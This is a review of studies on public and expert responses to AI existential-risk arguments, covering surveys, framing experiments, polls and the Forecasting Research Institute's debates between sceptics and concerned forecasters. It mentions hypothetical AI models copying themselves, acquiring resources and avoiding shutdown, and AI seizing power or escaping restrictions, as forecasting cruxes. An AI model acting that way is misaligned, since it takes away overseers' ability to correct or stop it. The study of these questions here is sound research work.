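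The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, for example through catastrophic tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent, which are closer to the plot of *AI 2027*, came next. But the 500 people were divided among eleven arguments, so each argument had only about 45 readers if the groups were equal, and the ranking could easily change in another sample.

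### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a more intensive test. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public talk in March 2026 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human goals better than earlier systems because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

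About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares used the midpoints of the ranges to calculate the average, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterward, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

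| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence that experts as a group became less worried. The larger rise among newcomers is more convincing, and it makes sense because people learn less from an argument they have already heard. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for everyone.

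Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject had no clear relation to their estimates, but afterwards those who were more familiar with it gave lower ones. This divergence isn't polarization in the usual sense, because the groups had not disagreed at the start. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who were impressed by the talk may have decided that they had known little before it.

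People's starting estimates did not significantly predict who changed their estimates. If the talk had polarized the audience, making worried people more worried and sceptics more sceptical, one might expect a relation between the two. But no group answered twice without attending, so the usual drift towards milder answers could have hidden a polarizing effect. With 89 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 would also have been hard to detect.

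There are other reasons for caution. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and more than half of those surveyed put the risk at 40% or higher beforehand. Some may have felt pressure to report more worry after an hour with the speaker, though they answered anonymously. Soares, who argued the case on stage, also co-wrote the paper about the talk's effects.

### Texts that only warn

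Most other experiments gave people warnings without opposing arguments. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim, and others described the scale of the problem with statistics. Every version increased concern about AI risks, so a report can persuade people without following a character. The stories about individuals increased concern more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling was set in a hypothetical future and followed the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. This is relevant to takeover scenarios, which also have to make readers care about something that hasn't happened.

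Articles about catastrophe also affected some views more than others. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as clearly less positive and became less confident that testing could make AI safe. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to takeover, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, so those two results are harder to interpret than the one on society.

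Tone also seems to matter. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's summary of her Oxford master's dissertation, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One article was frightening, one stressed hopeful efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article most increased people's ratings of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in AI development, although readers found it less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. The hopeful one did so slightly more than the others, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. Johanna urges caution about the results, partly because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

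Warnings that put a date on the danger had less effect. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. They told three of the groups that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the fourth no date. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs. Support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income hardly changed.

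Menon and Zhang suggest that disruption in 2060 may have seemed more credible than imminent disruption. If so, the early dates in *AI 2027* may have made some sceptical readers trust it less. But people given early dates did not differ significantly from people given late ones, so the advantage of 2060 could be due to chance. Participants also answered in March 2024, when 2026 may have seemed a much stranger date for disruption than it would after two more years of progress.

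Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more pessimistic about alarming scenarios. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them, while jobs and children had the most. They also argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth, but they did not test this on readers of the scenario. Their message test is evidence about what moves people to act rather than what they believe.

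### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, takeover scenarios could divide people who worry about different dangers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the critics' claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits.

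The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third, they rated that impact 0.11 points higher, which could be due to chance.

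The mixed results make a large distraction unlikely, though a small one is still possible in some circumstances. Participants in every group remained more convinced that AI would cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. That could reassure the critics, but five headlines take perhaps a minute to read, while spending an evening on a takeover scenario leaves less time for anything else.

### Did sceptics and worried readers move in opposite directions?

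Few of these studies both recorded people's starting views and included a comparison group that read no warning. Only Kestin and Soares report whether people's starting estimates predicted how their views changed.

| Study | Asked for views before reading | Comparison group | Compared people by starting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Yes | People who read the music argument | Not reported |
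| Kestin and Soares | Yes | None | Yes, no significant relation |
| Victim stories | Yes | Only people who read other stories | Not reported |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | People who read neutral articles about AI | Not reported |
| Johanna | No | Yes | No |
| Menon and Zhang | No | Yes | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No | Yes | Not reported |

In Johanna's results, the share of people who rated the existential risk from AI as extremely low was only a third as large among readers of the frightening article as in the control group. The share who rated it extremely high rose from 2% to 9%. If the article had made many sceptics more sceptical, the share giving extremely low ratings should have grown. These figures fit a general shift towards worry better than polarization, although we can't tell from them what each person would have answered without the article.

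Two of the datasets could provide a more direct test. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' earlier answers, but more than 700 other people in the study read neutral articles about AI and answered the same questions. Anyone could check whether the optimists and pessimists among the Doomsday readers changed their answers differently from those in the other groups. AI Impacts also published its data, and the people who read about music could serve as a comparison group, though a small one.

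In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan for an experiment on a different question, how technology affects work. Each of 1,500 people would see one of three videos: how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated idea in economics. The registration lists no results. Because each person would see only one video, the experiment could show how either account changes opinions about work, but not how people respond to seeing both.

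### What the public already believed in autumn 2026

People who read an AI takeover scenario in late 2026 have probably heard the idea before. In September, Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, drew more than 110 million views with a post, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

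Polls taken around that time found widespread worry, but the level depends heavily on the question:

- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.
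- In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Far more saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or of many lost jobs (65%).

None of these answers gives a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could truthfully say she is very concerned, and so could someone who thinks the chance is 60%. The polls therefore can't show how far apart sceptics and worried readers are, or whether the September debate moved them closer together. They also can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' average of 24%.

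When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This fits AI Impacts' finding that arguments about human activity raised risk estimates most. Readers may be more likely to doubt a story in which an AI takes control by itself than one in which a small group uses AI to seize power.

These attitudes do not yet divide Americans sharply by party. In the Politico poll, 61% of right-leaning and 72% of left-leaning voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that opinions about AI don't closely follow party or age. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, a wider gap, but the parties were almost twice as far apart on whether AI would increase inequality. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418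 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and wrote in March that AI had not become a strongly polarizing political issue in advanced democracies.

Readers' responses could change if party leaders take sides. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. People asked to judge an AI takeover scenario might then respond partly to the politicians who endorse or ridicule it. Experiments that don't tell readers which politicians or parties support an argument would be a poor guide to those responses.

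## Do experts and forecasters converge when they argue about AI risk?

Experts and forecasters converged very little when the Forecasting Research Institute had them argue about AI risk in 2022 and again in 2023. In the second project, people worried about AI lowered their risk estimates somewhat, but several attributed this to political news rather than the sceptics' arguments. Each side could explain the other's case fairly well but still rejected it.

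The first project ended before GPT-4 was released, and the second began a few weeks after, so their estimates are better evidence of how people respond to argument than of what forecasters think today.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together experts on AI and other dangers and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that neither group persuaded the other much, even though participants worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

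The groups often disagreed less about the near future. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, but the experts' was closer. This is evidence in the experts' favour, though one mathematics contest is weak evidence about which group is right about extinction by 2100.

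Readers of the results suggested several reasons for the stalemate. Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and had too little time to absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within teams seemed to decline as the tournament went on.

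### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its second project partly to test these criticisms. It ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree about a question work on it together. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%.

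The two groups debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. If they had been sceptical because they hadn't heard the case for worry, this much exposure to it should have changed their views a lot.

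The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if humanity went extinct, or if its population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and reasonably productive would not count.

| | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
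|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 5.8 |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% | 27.9 | 4.3 |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% | 23.3 | 4.2 |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds, the scale on which evidence of a given strength shifts every estimate by the same amount. The means converged even less, because both fell by nearly the same amount in log-odds.

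Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, credited the growing response to AI from governments and the public. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. A fifth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which doesn't suggest they felt reassured. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

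No similar group made forecasts over the same two months without debating, so we can't tell how much the debate contributed. If the political news would have lowered the concerned participants' estimates anyway, the debate may have had almost no effect. The usual drift towards milder answers is less of a worry here than in the death penalty experiments, because the institute chose its participants before they gave their first estimates in this project.

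### Could each side explain the other's case?

After the project, Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed all participants on the three best arguments for each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did: extinction requires many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics likewise knew that the concerned participants cited rapid progress, the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals, and companies' incentives to be careless.

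When the sceptics summarized the case for worry, they left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the omission.

The omission matters because this argument reverses the sceptics' own reasoning. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, with the same odds, the chance of survival is about 3% and the risk is about 97%. One concerned participant called these starting points "default-success" and "default-failure". People with different defaults can agree about how hard each step is and still reach very different estimates of the total risk.

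Rosenberg and colleagues report evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement. They call this evidence "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. The participants clearly knew most of each other's arguments, but some complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and listing an opponent's points is easier than seeing how they fit together.

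### Which discoveries would change their minds?

Much of the project was a search for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger question. Participants and organizers produced about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline in 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out the remaining figure from a simple identity:

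risk now = chance of the event × risk if it happens + chance it doesn't happen × risk if it doesn't

The table gives group medians for five of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always satisfy the identity.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
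| Evaluators conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
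| Global corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% / 25.8% | 5% | 0.05% / 0.11% |

The first question is whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will reach that conclusion by the end of 2030. This question did the most to reduce expected disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a concerned participant and a sceptic, whom they call Yael and Blake.

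| | Yael | Blake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators reach this conclusion | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 19.4% | 0.20% | 19.2 |

Yael gave the event a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single estimate of about 22% and concluded that learning whether it happened would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

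Even that small figure depends on giving weight to the sceptic's forecast of what evaluators will find. The average gap after 2030 will be almost two points smaller than today's if Blake's 15% is right, but unchanged if Yael's 31.5% is right, because her present estimate already averages the two possible futures.

The choice of scale matters again. In percentage points, the groups would converge mainly if evaluators found nothing and the concerned participants lowered their estimates slightly. In log-odds, they would converge more after a positive finding. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 5.8 to about 3.5. The sceptics' estimate would still be low, but a tenfold rise would mean they had treated the finding as strong evidence.

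The concerned participants disagreed about whether a positive finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. A sceptic named James objected that the models might only just have these abilities. The question also requires evaluators to conclude that models have all three abilities outside the laboratory, so one report of an AI agent escaping its restrictions would not settle the question.

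Progress in ordinary skills was a much weaker crux. Both groups thought AI would probably pass the project's test of coding ability by 2030 (65% and 70%), but the median sceptic's estimate of the risk was 0.12% whether it did or not. Better AI since 2023 has therefore not necessarily alarmed people like these. Participants also disagreed about what very fast economic growth would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, ten of the 22 would think the risk higher, eight would think it lower, and four would not change their estimates. Some would take such growth as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

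All these conditional estimates are shaky. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if those disasters happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Several also lowered their estimates in response to political attention to AI, although concerned participants had often said that particular policies would hardly affect their views, so people may not know in advance what would change their minds.

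### More agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about its consequences, with the median concerned participant predicting that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045 and the median sceptic predicting 2450.

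The sceptics expected several delays. Some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, and companies or governments might decide not to deploy what they had built.

At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

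| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 3.8 |
| Any of the wider range of harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| Any of the wider range of harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 0.4 |

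Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that different expectations about the long term explain part of the disagreement. But the last row covers both more harms and more time than the first. On the log-odds scale, most of the gap closes when the question covers more harms, even if it still ends at 2100. In percentage points, the gap closes only when the question covers a longer period. Both changes seem to matter, and the data don't support the view that the groups disagree only about timing.

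The two groups also disagree about what will go wrong, which the 30% and 40% figures don't show. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by then, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. A sceptic who worries about oppressive governments using AI and a researcher who worries about AI systems seizing power can both say 35% without agreeing about a takeover. Listing the harms separately may also have raised some estimates, as it does when people judge causes of death.

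### Distrust of long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to general differences in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that a chain of theoretical steps could predict the future. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humans will go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

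Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether this is a difference in outlook. One said the concerned group might trust long arguments only when they are about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another suggested that the group's position forces it to make long arguments, because people who expect a break with the past have to explain why, while those who expect continuity can point to the historical record. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough.

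That reply has some force, but the superforecasters built their record on shorter-term questions. In one large forecasting project, questions were open for 214 days on average. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades. The sceptics' record therefore gives good reason to trust their forecasts about next year, but much less reason to trust those about 2100.

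The groups also trusted different people. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates. People may expect that whatever changed the mind of someone they trust would also convince them, so this need not be blind loyalty. Because the groups trust different people, the same announcement can widen the gap between them. If the alignment researchers remain equally worried, the concerned group's median rises to 32% and the sceptics' stays at 0.1%.

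### People chosen because they disagree

The project tested argument on people who were unlikely to change their minds. The sceptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament, and anyone persuaded there to adopt a high estimate would not have qualified for the group. The concerned group worked on AI safety or knew the subject well, so they had presumably heard most of the objections. At the Harvard event, too, people who called themselves experts mostly kept their estimates, while newcomers became more worried. That 22 committed people did not converge is therefore weak evidence about how a reader new to the subject would respond.

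Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects seem to change their minds more often, though seldom completely. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics, for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. One participant wrote that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". About 34% reported that they or their adversary had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

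These are self-reports, which were a poor guide to measured change in the death penalty and video game studies. The answers also tended to favor the scholars giving them. Five said their adversary had not moved far enough given the evidence, and none said the results fitted the adversary's view better than their own. All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so people who quit in frustration are missing. The true rate of updating could easily be lower than 34%.

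Even so, these scholars had an advantage over the AI forecasters. When two psychologists disagree about memory, they can design an experiment together, agree beforehand on what each result would mean, and run it. One participant in Isch and colleagues' study said the work had shown when their own idea held and when their adversary's did. The AI forecasters spent eight weeks exchanging arguments that many of them already knew, and most of the evidence they agreed to look for was not due until 2030.
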